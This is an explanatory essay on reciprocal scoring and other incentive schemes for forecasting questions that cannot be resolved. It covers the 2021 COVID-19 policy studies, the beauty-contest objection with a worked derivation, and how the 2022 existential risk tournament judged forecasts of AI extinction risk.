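# Reciprocal scoring and other methods for forecasting AI questions that cannot be resolved

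## Questions without answers, and the 2021 proposal to score forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is a way to pay forecasters for good answers to questions whose true answers won't be known in time to judge them. An organiser splits forecasters into two separate groups, asks everyone the same question, and pays each person based on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the method for long-range questions and for questions about what a policy would do, and tested it in two studies. Advanced AI raises many questions of both kinds. For example, "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" has an answer, but hardly anyone forecasting today can expect to be paid for getting it right.

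### Proper scoring, and where it stops working

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to events, and the organiser scores the forecasts once it is known whether the events happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

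If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, her squared error will be 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so her expected error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90% instead, perhaps to sound decisive, the two errors become 0.01 and 0.81, and her expected error rises to 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports r has an expected error of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Her report affects only the second term, which is zero only when r = p, so she minimizes her expected error by reporting what she believes.

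A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her true belief. (This assumes that she cares about her expected score and is indifferent to risk.) *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for paying people whose answers nobody can check, and concludes that none of them should replace proper scoring where the truth is available. Under proper scoring, honesty is a forecaster's best policy whatever the others do, but every alternative turns forecasting into a game in which her best answer can depend on theirs.

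But proper scoring needs an outcome, and some questions never supply one that an organiser can use.

Questions about the far future are the obvious example of questions without answers. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030. Forecasters would have to wait thirteen years to be paid, and trust that somebody would still be there to pay them. Questions about policies that nobody tries are worse, because waiting doesn't help. A government never sees what would have followed from the option it rejected.

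Another problem is that forecasters can have an incentive to understate the risk of a catastrophe. In Lehmann's small-scale example, a manager asks a forecaster for the chance that his firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and will pay her at the end of the quarter. If the firm goes bankrupt, she gets nothing whatever she said, so she should care only about her score if it survives. In that case, the squared error of a reported probability r is r², which is smallest at r = 0. She should therefore report 0 whether she privately believes the chance is 1% or 60%. The incentive is the same when the question is about human extinction.

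Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule stays proper if the organiser applies it only with some fixed probability, so forecasters have reason to be honest about whether ten studies will replicate as long as somebody might rerun one of them. Questions about extinction are different because the chance of payment depends on the answer.

### Why two conditional forecasts don't add up to a causal effect

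Policy questions have a second problem, even when deaths or damages are easy to count. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a mask mandate would save lives in a pandemic. She might ask for two forecasts, one of deaths if the government mandates masks and one of deaths if it doesn't, and treat the difference as the mandate's effect.

Karger and colleagues warn against this because, although a mandate may lower deaths, high deaths also make a mandate more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe pandemic and a mild one are equally likely, and that without a mandate they would kill 500,000 and 200,000 people respectively. A mandate would cut deaths by a tenth in either case. The government imposes one 80% of the time if the pandemic is severe and 20% of the time if it is mild. A forecaster who believes all this should predict 0.8 × 450,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 396,000 deaths given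 a mandate, and 0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 260,000 given none. Her honest forecasts make the mandate appear to kill 136,000 people, though she is certain it would save lives in either case. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* described this difficulty of inferring causes from correlations as the endogeneity problem, "but for the future instead of the past".

The paper's fix is to ask forecasters for a baseline forecast, and then for a second forecast that assumes the government implements the policy immediately, with everything else held equal. Forecasters then don't have to consider the circumstances in which a mandate would pass, because news of the mandate carries no information about how bad the pandemic is. The policy has to be immediate because, if the question concerned a mandate a year from now, forecasters would have to average over all the states the pandemic might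 be in by then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, make the same point about conditional forecasts with a carbon tax, which could look useless if politicians would pass it only once Florida was under water.

(One wrinkle is that the baseline already includes some chance that the government adopts the policy anyway, so the difference measures immediate adoption against the world as it stands. An organiser who wants adoption against non-adoption has to add a third question, which assumes no immediate implementation.)

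The second question is the one policy-makers need answered, but no outcome will ever resolve it, because governments don't implement policies overnight with all else equal. An organiser who asks it needs some way other than proper scoring to reward forecasters.

### Earlier ways to pay for answers nobody can check

The simplest idea is to reward people for agreeing, which is called output agreement. In the ESP game, an online image-labelling game from 2004, two players see the same picture and score points whenever both type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock will type "bird" if she doubts that her partner knows the species. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved that output agreement has an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing theirs alone) where players report what is common knowledge between them.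 They also showed that no scheme without verification can guarantee more detailed information unless its designer makes assumptions about who knows what, and that, under very weak conditions, any scheme without verification has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the evidence.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced peer prediction, which rewards a rater for how well her report predicts another rater's report. In its worked example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if it is good and 45% if it is bad. A buyer who had a bad experience still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one, so paying her for matching the next report would tempt her to lie. Instead, the organiser computes the probability her report implies for the next buyer's report and scores that probability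 with a proper scoring rule. An honest "bad" implies a 54% chance of a good report, which is what she believes. A false "good" implies 71%, which she believes is too high, and under the logarithmic rule the lie lowers her expected score from −0.69 to −0.75. The method requires all raters to share the same prior beliefs and the organiser to know them. Honesty is also only one of the equilibria. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people who played a very simple version repeatedly soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while a control group on fixed pay was more truthful.

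The Bayesian truth serum drops the requirement that the organiser know the prior. In Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores highly if it turns out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. If 30% of people pick an answer and the average prediction was 20%, that answer does well even though most people rejected it. This works because a person should treat her own view as some evidence that others share it, and so expect it to be more common than the crowd predicts. The respondents must still share a prior, and the method needs many respondents and answers that fall into categories. In practice, hardly anybody can follow the scoring. According to Lehmann, most experiments on the truth serum just told people that honesty would maximise their pay, so they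 tested the effect of that assurance rather than the effect of the scoring.

Proxy scoring is the method closest to ordinary forecasting. Witkowski and colleagues keep the squared-error rule but replace the outcome with an estimate, the proxy, so a forecaster who reports y earns 1 − (y − proxy)². They proved that this is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average. A forecaster who knows that the proxy is five points too high on average does best by reporting five points too high as well. Their proxy was the average of everyone's forecasts, moved further from 50%, so an average of 70% became about 84%. On 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, scores against this proxy predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against the real outcomes did. They conceded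 that any such proxy will be slightly biased in practice, and that building it from the forecasters' own reports brings back the untruthful equilibria.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger and colleagues also use a crowd in place of the truth, but they are choosy about who is in it. In outline:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, ideally superforecasters (generalists who were highly accurate in past tournaments).
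2. She splits them into two teams that cannot communicate. Within a team, people share sources and argue.
3. Each forecaster submits a forecast, knowing that her target is the median forecast of the other team.
4. Each forecaster receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between her forecast and that median.

If the other team's median for some catastrophe is 4%, the squared distance (in percentage points) is 4 for a forecaster who said 6% and 36 for one who said 10%. Both forecasters learn their results within days. Each team acts as the reference panel for the other, so Lehmann classes the method as output agreement played between groups.

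That description is cause for suspicion, because output agreement has bad equilibria. Karger and colleagues trace the idea to Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges try to guess one another's favourites, and the main objection to the method also comes from that contest. They illustrate the problem with a toy example. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 (no effort), 100 million (a quick search) or 500 million (serious modelling). They win a large prize if all three give the same number, and nothing otherwise.

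There are three equilibria in pure strategies: everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. If two forecasters say 0, the third loses her prize if she does the modelling and says 500 million. The organiser can't forbid the lazy answers because she doesn't know which answer is the careful one.

Now suppose that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know at least one such person is in the game, and that anyone who does the work arrives at the same number. Bob can no longer win by answering 0, because Anna will not answer 0. Nor can he win by answering 100 million or by randomising between the options. He can win only by doing the modelling himself, which he will do if the prize is worth the effort. Charlie reasons the same way, so the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which everyone answers 500 million. Bob and Charlie don't need to know which player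 always does the work, and the argument holds for a million players as well as for three.

It depends heavily on the all-or-nothing prize, though. In the version that Karger and colleagues recommend for real use, the target is a team median, and one diligent person doesn't move a median. If everyone but Anna says 0 on two teams of twelve, both medians are 0, so everyone but Anna is already giving the best-paid answer, and the lazy equilibrium returns. To rule it out, forecasters have to believe that enough of the other team is diligent to shift the median. That is a much stronger belief, and it makes the method depend mostly on who is recruited.

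### The formal model

The paper also offers a model, adapted from work by the economists Myatt and Wallace, in which forecasters care about the truth for its own sake as well as about the prize. The organiser wants to know a number θ. Each forecaster chooses how much effort e to spend, at a cost C(e), and receives a private signal θᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1/e. Signals are therefore right on average, and more effort makes them more precise. Before the signals arrive, nobody has any reason to favour one value of θ over another (a flat prior). The forecaster then reports f, and her utility is

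U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average of everybody's forecasts, α is how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for being close to the others. (The model uses the average for convenience. The studies used the median so that a few outliers couldn't drag the target around.)

To find her best report, set the derivative with respect to f to zero:

α(f − E[θ|θᵢ]) + π(f − E[f̄|θᵢ]) = 0

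which gives

f = α/(α+π) · E[θ|θᵢ] + π/(α+π) · E[f̄|θᵢ].

The 2021 paper omits the division by α + π from this formula. That can't be right, because with α = π = 1, a forecaster who expected both the truth and the average to be 100 would report 200. The technical appendix to the 2022 report by Karger and colleagues has the correct weights.

So she reports a weighted average of her best guess at the truth and her best guess at what the others will say. With a flat prior, her best guess at the truth is her signal, θᵢ. If the others report their own signals and there are very many of them, their errors cancel and f̄ equals θ, so her best guess at f̄ is also θᵢ. The weighted average is therefore θᵢ, so everyone reports her own signal, and the prize gives no one a reason to depart from her best guess at the truth.

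Forecasters can settle on a shared distortion only if they care about nothing but the prize. Suppose everyone adds a constant b to her signal. Then f̄ is θ + b, and each forecaster's best reply is to add π/(α+π) · b. If forecasters have even a little intrinsic interest in the truth, α is above zero and this is less than b, so b must be zero in equilibrium. Any b is an equilibrium when α is zero.

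When all forecasters report their signals, each one's expected loss is (α + π)/e + C(e), so raising the prize π makes more effort e worthwhile. Without reciprocal scoring, the organiser has no such prize to raise, because she can't pay people for closeness to a number she never sees.

These results depend heavily on the flat prior. Suppose that there is a well-known published estimate of 100, that a forecaster's own research says 200, and that she trusts the two equally. Her best guess is 150. But she knows that the others have all seen the published figure, while their private research will differ from hers, so she expects the average forecast to be closer to 100 than her own best guess is. If everyone reasons this way and the prize matters as much to them as the truth (π = α), she reports about 133. If the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, she reports about 109. A larger prize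 still leads forecasters to give the question more attention, but it now also draws their reports towards what everybody already knows, much as Waggoner and Chen's theorem suggests. This could affect questions about AI risk, which have many well-known published estimates.

### Four worries and their remedies

Karger and colleagues say outright that the method is not "knave-proof", and they go through four ways in which it could fail.

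The first is that a forecaster expects the other team to be biased. If she thinks they are too optimistic about pandemics, she will adjust her own forecast to match. The remedy is to recruit people with a record of accurate forecasts, so that she no longer expects to gain by assuming they are biased. The 2022 report adds that neither team should be able to guess the other's leanings, because a forecaster who thinks she is facing a panel of China hawks can skip the research and give the forecast she thinks a hawk would give.

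The second worry is private information. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in a language few others read. It changes her mind, but if the other team hasn't seen it, using it will cost her money. The remedy is large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With a 1% chance each, however, the whole team misses it about 60% of the time. Whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to shift the median.

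The paper admits that laziness is harder to police. It suggests choosing forecasters who value their reputation among teammates, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to the team's discussion, and running a side competition in which outside judges rate the written rationales for creativity, logic and evidence. The competition rewards reasoning, which the organiser can observe, so it doesn't depend on the other team.

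Finally, forecasters can cheat. Two friends on opposite teams can agree on a number and split the winnings, which is impossible when forecasts are scored against the real outcome. To prevent this, the 2021 paper proposes keeping teams anonymous, having organisers monitor the discussions, and using more than two teams, with each forecaster scored against the other teams' aggregates or against randomly chosen members of them. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten was unsure that these measures would stop "a dedicated cheater", but guessed that every tournament is cheatable in theory and that most work well enough anyway.

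## What the 2021 studies found, and the objection that forecasters would predict opinion instead of reality

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon be resolved, because it is hard to check a method on questions without answers. They then used it on questions about COVID-19 policy that would never be resolved.

### An experiment on questions with answers

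In early June 2021 they asked people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants, to forecast ten quantities for 30 June. These included new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil, the S&P 500 and the day's highest temperature in Central Park. For each quantity participants gave a median forecast and four other percentiles (the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th). After exclusions there were 1,284 participants, in three randomly assigned groups:

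- The Brier group (423 people) competed for five $100 prizes, which went to the forecasters who came closest to what happened.
- The reciprocal group (428 people) competed for the same prizes, which went to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters.
- The control group (433 people) had no accuracy incentive. Five of them won $100 in a lottery.

The panel consisted of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions. Karger and colleagues standardized everyone's squared errors so that the control group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower is better. (Even the control group's median is below 0, because a few wild forecasts pull the average up.)

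| Group | Error of median forecasts | Error across all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

*Each figure is the median for the group.*

The main measure was the error of the median forecasts. On this measure, the Brier and reciprocal groups were almost identical (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On the full distributions, the Brier group did better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03), which still beat the control group. The full distributions matter for catastrophes, where the organiser cares a lot about the tails.

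The lack of a significant difference between the two methods also doesn't establish that they work equally well. Measured by group averages instead of medians, the Brier group beat the control group by 0.18 and the reciprocal group beat it by 0.12. Given the spread of scores, the true gap between the two methods could plausibly be as large as 0.19, which is about as large as the Brier group's entire lead over the control group.

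The comparison has two further problems. First, the researchers asked the control group for opinions of the kind people give when "talking with friends", but told the other groups that they hoped to discover new superforecasters. Some of the improvement over the control group may have come from that invitation rather than from the scoring. Second, only the top five in each group won a prize. Lehmann objects to top prizes in general because they distort the incentives under study. Someone who needs to beat 400 rivals may do better with a bold forecast than with an honest one, so with these prizes even the Brier group didn't face a proper scoring rule.

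Lehmann's main criticism is that the experiment didn't test the method that Karger and colleagues proposed. In reciprocal scoring, two similar groups predict each other's forecasts. In the experiment, ordinary participants predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, who were themselves competing to predict the actual outcomes. Lehmann therefore considers the set-up closer to proxy scoring, with the panel's forecasts as the proxy. A participant who thought the superforecasters knew much more than she did had a good reason to aim for the truth, and the instructions told her to do so, because superforecasters "are known to be very accurate".

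This matters because people worry about circularity. If the panel is trying to predict reality, participants can't settle into a lazy or biased equilibrium with it. The participants also seem to have had little idea what the panel would say. The reciprocal group's median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000 and far from the superforecasters' 75,000. The reciprocal group apparently fell back on their own best guesses, as one would hope, but they had little alternative.

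### Two teams forecast the effects of COVID-19 policies

For the 2020 policy tournament, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records. The teams worked separately for two weeks that summer, and reciprocal scoring determined their bonuses, so each team tried to predict the other's forecasts. They forecast US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then if the government immediately adopted any one of 13 policies. Eleven of the policies were single measures, such as a federal mask mandate, and two were bundles.

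The teams ranked the policies in a similar order by how many lives they would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would be an identical order). When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts, a mask mandate combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first. Forecasters expected it to save over 40,000 lives that year. A $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked last.

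Some of this agreement was easy to come by. A ban on gatherings of more than 10 people should save at least as many lives as a ban on gatherings of more than 50, and a bundle should usually beat its own components. The forecasters could also read the same research. That makes it hard to learn much from comparing their ranking with published studies, as Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten: a forecaster might simply find the best paper and report its results. The comparison was mixed in any case. Later research agreed with the forecasters that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. (Karger and colleagues suggest that their version of the order was stricter than most of the real ones.)

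The baseline forecasts are more informative because they resolved. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Karger and colleagues describe this as close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, but their appendix puts that percentile at 333,000 and the 95th at 450,000. The forecasts for 2021 were worse. The median was about 110,000 and the 95th percentile was 300,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

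Reciprocal scoring probably didn't cause these errors. Other projections for 2020 were similar as late as that September, and no comparison group was forecasting under Brier scoring. But a proper score would eventually have exposed the mistake. Reciprocal scoring could not, because two teams that share an error agree just as they would if both were right. If the other team's median was near 280,000, a forecaster who correctly said 379,000 would have scored worse than one who said 280,000.

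Karger and colleagues also asked the forecasters in an anonymous survey whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes reported something else, and estimated the difference at about 15% on average. The most common reason, chosen by seven people, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's median "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

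### The beauty-contest objection

Those seven forecasters did what critics of the method expected. Alexander discussed the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021), after hearing about it at a meetup but before seeing the paper. He gave the example of a tournament on whether nuclear war will destroy civilization by 2100, and noted that forecasters might all coordinate on a round number, such as one thousand. He thought the organiser could probably prevent this by including one expert who makes an educated guess outside the contest.

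He was more worried about forecasters who know something the others don't. A forecaster who overhears Vladimir Putin planning to start a nuclear war tomorrow could make a lot of money in a prediction market. In a beauty contest, she should keep quiet and leave her forecast unchanged, since the other teams didn't hear him. The same goes for a forecaster who thinks of a clever argument that she doesn't expect others to find.

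Sempere made the same complaint in *Better scoring rules* in April 2022. He wrote that forecasters under reciprocal scoring have an incentive to predict "the opinion which will be mainstream among forecasters" instead of reality.

Karger and colleagues' formal model avoids this problem only by assuming a flat prior. In the earlier example, with a published estimate of 100 and a private research estimate of 200, forecasts drifted towards the published figure. If we give all the forecasters a common prior, we can work out how far their forecasts drift in general.

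Suppose everyone starts from the same well-known estimate, μ. Each forecaster then does her own research and gets a private signal θᵢ of the true value θ. If she is honest, she reports a weighted average,

wθᵢ + (1 − w)μ,

where w is the weight her signal deserves. It is close to 1 if her research is much more informative than the published estimate, and close to 0 if it adds little.

As before, her best report is a mixture of her best guess at the truth and her best guess at the others' average. Let r = π/(α + π) be the prize's share of what she cares about, so that the others' average gets weight r and the truth gets 1 − r. Now suppose the other forecasters each put some weight c on their own signals and 1 − c on μ. In a large group the errors in their signals cancel, so their average forecast is

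cθ + (1 − c)μ.

She doesn't know θ, so she substitutes her best guess at it, wθᵢ + (1 − w)μ. She therefore expects the others' average to be

cwθᵢ + (1 − cw)μ.

Her own signal gets a weight of w in her guess at the truth but only cw in her guess at the average. The weight on her signal in her report is therefore (1 − r)w + rcw. In equilibrium she treats her signal as everybody else treats theirs, so this must equal c, and solving gives

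c = (1 − r)w / (1 − rw).

If w = 0.5 and r = 0.8, then c is about 0.17. A forecaster who should split her trust equally between the published estimate and her own research instead gives her research a sixth of the weight. In the example of 100 and 200, she reports 117. If she cares only about the prize (r = 1), c is 0 and she repeats the published estimate. With a flat prior, w is 1, so c is 1 for any r below 1, which is the result that Karger and colleagues found. (The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin derived an equivalent weight in 2002, in a model of how people use public information.)

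So the objection is right about the direction of the bias, and recruiting more forecasters doesn't reduce it, because c doesn't depend on how many there are. The bias can arise even if no forecaster is lazy or dishonest by temperament.

The common prior also affects whether the prize encourages research. In the same model with w = 0.8 and r = 0.8, a little extra research is worth about 1.5 times as much to a forecaster as it would be without the prize. With w = 0.5, it is worth only 0.56 times as much, because a forecaster who expects the others to mostly repeat the published estimate can match them without much research. A bigger prize can therefore reduce research on questions where private research is hard and everyone knows the published estimates.

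The size of this problem in practice depends on r, which nobody has measured. The survey gives some reason to think r was modest for the COVID-19 forecasters, most of whom said they never shaded their forecasts. Teams also reduce the problem if their members pool what they know. Suppose that each of twelve teammates has an independent signal as informative as the published estimate. Alone, each has w = 0.5, but the pooled signal has w = 12/13, and with r = 0.8 the equilibrium weight rises from 0.17 to 0.71. The gain would be much smaller if all twelve had read the same three reports, because they would have something closer to one signal than to twelve.

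### Finding a fact is different from moving the median

The 2021 paper's reply to the private-information worry was that, if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, at least one of them almost certainly will. But the forecaster's prize depends on the team's median, and on average only five of the 50 would find the article. The chance that a majority find it independently is about one in ten trillion, so it is unlikely to move the median much unless the few who find it can persuade the rest.

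Suppose the article would raise an honest forecast from 5% to 20%, and a forecaster who has read it thinks there is a 30% chance that the other team's median will rise by the same amount. If she cares only about the prize, she should report the median she expects, which is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%. She should report 20% only if she is certain that the other team's median will rise to 20%.

The article might easily persuade the other team if it contains a fact that anyone can look up, such as a death count. It is less likely to persuade them if it contains an argument, as much writing about AI risk does. Even if the other team's members find the article and believe it, they have to judge whether the first team's median will move. Both teams could know about the article and mostly ignore it, because neither is confident that the other will act on it.

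### Proposed repairs

Sempere proposed two scoring rules to replace reciprocal scoring. He considered the first, Amplified Oracle, more elegant than reciprocal scoring, and called the second, Amplify a Bayesian, more speculative. Amplified Oracle builds on a third rule of his, Beat the house, which modifies the logarithmic scoring rule to give forecasters a reason to collaborate and let the organiser divide a fixed pot of money among them.

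Karger himself helped design another fix. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) accept that paying people for agreeing with a peer does not in general give them an incentive to report truthfully. A forecaster whose peer can't see her report has an incentive to hedge towards the common prior, as in the derivation above. The paper's solution is to let later forecasters see earlier reports.

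Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the previous forecasts, adds whatever she knows, and reports a new probability. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The final forecast is then used in place of the true outcome, and each earlier forecaster earns money according to how much she improved on the forecast before hers. The last few forecasters get a flat fee.

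For example, suppose the current forecast is 10%, a forecaster moves it to 20%, and the market eventually closes at 25%. Her score is

0.25 × ln(0.20/0.10) + 0.75 × ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ 0.085.

If the market had closed back at 10%, her score would have been about −0.037. The forecaster who overheard Putin now has a reason to share what she knows, because later forecasters can see her forecast, learn from it, and keep the market near it until the close.

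However, because later forecasters see her report, she might exaggerate to pull the final forecast towards her own, or towards certainty, since two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones. The last few people therefore get a flat fee, so that everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast has several others after her, whose independent information largely removes her influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough people in between, honest reporting is an equilibrium. In other equilibria everybody repeats the same number, but these pay nothing because nobody improves on the previous forecast.

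The proof relies on strong assumptions. Forecasters must share a prior and know that the others are rational. Their signals must be independent once the true answer is fixed, and each signal must carry a minimum amount of information. Later forecasters must also be able to infer what an earlier forecaster knew from the probability she reported. This last assumption seems especially doubtful for a question like human extinction, where a jump from 5% to 40% might come from a new argument, a different starting point or someone who isn't answering seriously. Srinivasan and colleagues left testing to future work and noted that the independence assumption may fail when research takes effort.

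Lehmann describes two experiments on older self-resolving markets, which also paid out on their own prices. In 2020 Ahlstrom-Vij had people trade on the share of black balls in an urn and found a self-resolving market as accurate as an ordinary one. But very few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have realised which kind of market they were in. In 2012 Slamka and colleagues compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market, using only 78 people. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

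### What other experiments suggest about these incentives

The most discouraging result comes from a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which people were less truthful under peer prediction than under fixed pay. Lehmann points out that the conditions favoured fixed pay. Each player only had to report a signal she had already received, so honesty took no effort, and the same people played many rounds while able to see the possible earnings. A one-off forecasting tournament gives people less opportunity to learn how to collude, and it requires effort, which fixed pay doesn't reward.

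In a 2025 experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants did have to work for their information. They guessed which of two boxes the experimenters had chosen, and could do a tedious task to see a marble from that box. The researchers explained the payments in full and didn't suggest that honesty was the best strategy. Participants did the most tasks when their pay depended on the right answer, fewer when it depended on other people's answers, and the fewest when it was fixed. The extra information also made their guesses more accurate. This is good evidence that a reward based on other people's answers can motivate effort, though guessing about marbles doesn't involve much mainstream opinion.

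In a 2025 study, Atanasov and colleagues (including Karger and Tetlock) examined forecasts of low-probability events, which are closer to the questions that matter for catastrophic risk. They found that proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than offering no incentive, and about as accurate as the Brier score did. This fits with the 2021 experiment, in which a panel of superforecasters served as the proxy.

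Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet adopt any of these methods in science, policy or business, because the evidence is too sparse and too weak. He calls the results for reciprocal scoring "very promising", but he wants to see how skilled forecasters respond to it, since they may be better at colluding, and whether experts will withhold what only they know. He also thinks researchers have been using the wrong benchmark. When nobody can check the answer, the alternative to these methods is to ask people what they think, and in his view that mostly works fine.

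## Intersubjective accuracy in forecasts of AI risk, from the 2022 tournament to 2026

Superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight. Simply asking people what they think, as Lehmann recommends, is less helpful when they disagree this much, and an organiser needs some way to decide whom to believe. One possible way is to compare their intersubjective accuracy, which here means their skill at predicting other people's forecasts.

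In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues argued for using intersubjective accuracy. They call real outcomes the gold standard for judging forecasters, and other people's judgments the silver standard. The silver standard is worse, but it is available within days and can be used to judge things that have no outcomes, such as whether a question was worth asking.

The simplest use of reciprocal scoring is "shadowing", in which the organiser accompanies each question that won't resolve for years with a request that each team predict the other team's median. Karger and colleagues expected these predictions to lose accuracy more slowly as the questions got more distant, because people take more care when they will get feedback soon than when they will get it in 2040. They had no data yet to test this hypothesis. Teams can also predict each other's views on which questions that resolve sooner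 are most informative. The paper arranges these questions into conditional trees.

For explanations, the paper goes back to the gold standard. Each team writes rationales for the other to read, and a rationale earns the average improvement in its readers' squared errors:

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

where p is a reader's forecast beforehand, Δ is how far the rationale moved it, and y is the outcome. A rationale that moves a reader from 20% to 30% earns 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15 if the event happens and loses 0.05 if it doesn't, so a team gains nothing by being persuasive and wrong. But this can't reward a good argument about extinction, because the question has to resolve first.

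Policy estimates have no such check. Teams estimate how much each policy would reduce the chance of a catastrophe in absolute terms, so halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 counts a hundred times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000. They also predict each other's estimates. Karger and colleagues concede that agreement between the teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", as it did when both teams forecast too few COVID-19 deaths. The researchers would trust silver measures only if they reduce noise or bias, or predict something that an organiser can check.

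### How the 2022 tournament rewarded long-run forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger runs with Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg, tried some of these ideas in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, before the organisers merged these groups into mixed teams for a second discussion. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and discussions, and everyone could revise their forecasts once more. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks.

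The organisers promised accuracy prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030 once those years had passed. For later dates they used a form of reciprocal scoring. Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's overview of the AI results, explains that participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. Closer predictions earned higher reciprocal scores. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that bonuses went to people who both predicted others well and wrote persuasive rationales.

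In the 2021 design, a single number served as both a forecast and a guess at the other team's median, so a forecaster with an unusual view expected to lose money by reporting it. The 2022 tournament asked for the two separately. She could give 20% as her own forecast, predict 1% for the superforecasters, and lose nothing. This removes the incentive to move her forecast towards mainstream opinion, but it also leaves her with no direct financial reason to get her own answer about 2100 right, because that answer doesn't affect her reciprocal score. The score measures how well she knows other people's views, which may or may not make her own forecast more credible.

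### The best predictors of others were the least worried

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points out that forecasters with higher intersubjective accuracy tended to give much lower estimates of risk. Superforecasters in the top fifth for intersubjective accuracy put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

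For AI alone, Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group:

| Group | Extinction from AI by 2100 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All superforecasters (88) | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| All AI experts (about 30) | 3% | 12% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 0.24% | 3% |

*Each figure is a group median.*

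Clancy wanted to know whether faster science is worth the added risk of engineered pandemics, and the answer depended partly on whose extinction forecasts he used. He thought there was about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters were right rather than the experts. One of his reasons was that the people best at predicting others' forecasts "plausibly best understand their opponents' arguments", and they gave lower estimates of extinction risk.

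Clancy had two other reasons. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance to a catastrophe from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes, while the least worried third gave it 0.01%. This difference seems to reflect temperament more than knowledge of AI. Clancy finds it plausible that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes, but sees no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes should do well in forecasting tournaments. He also cites a 2014 project in which experts forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022. Their midpoint estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one occurred.

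Intersubjective accuracy could favour low estimates for a much duller reason, though.

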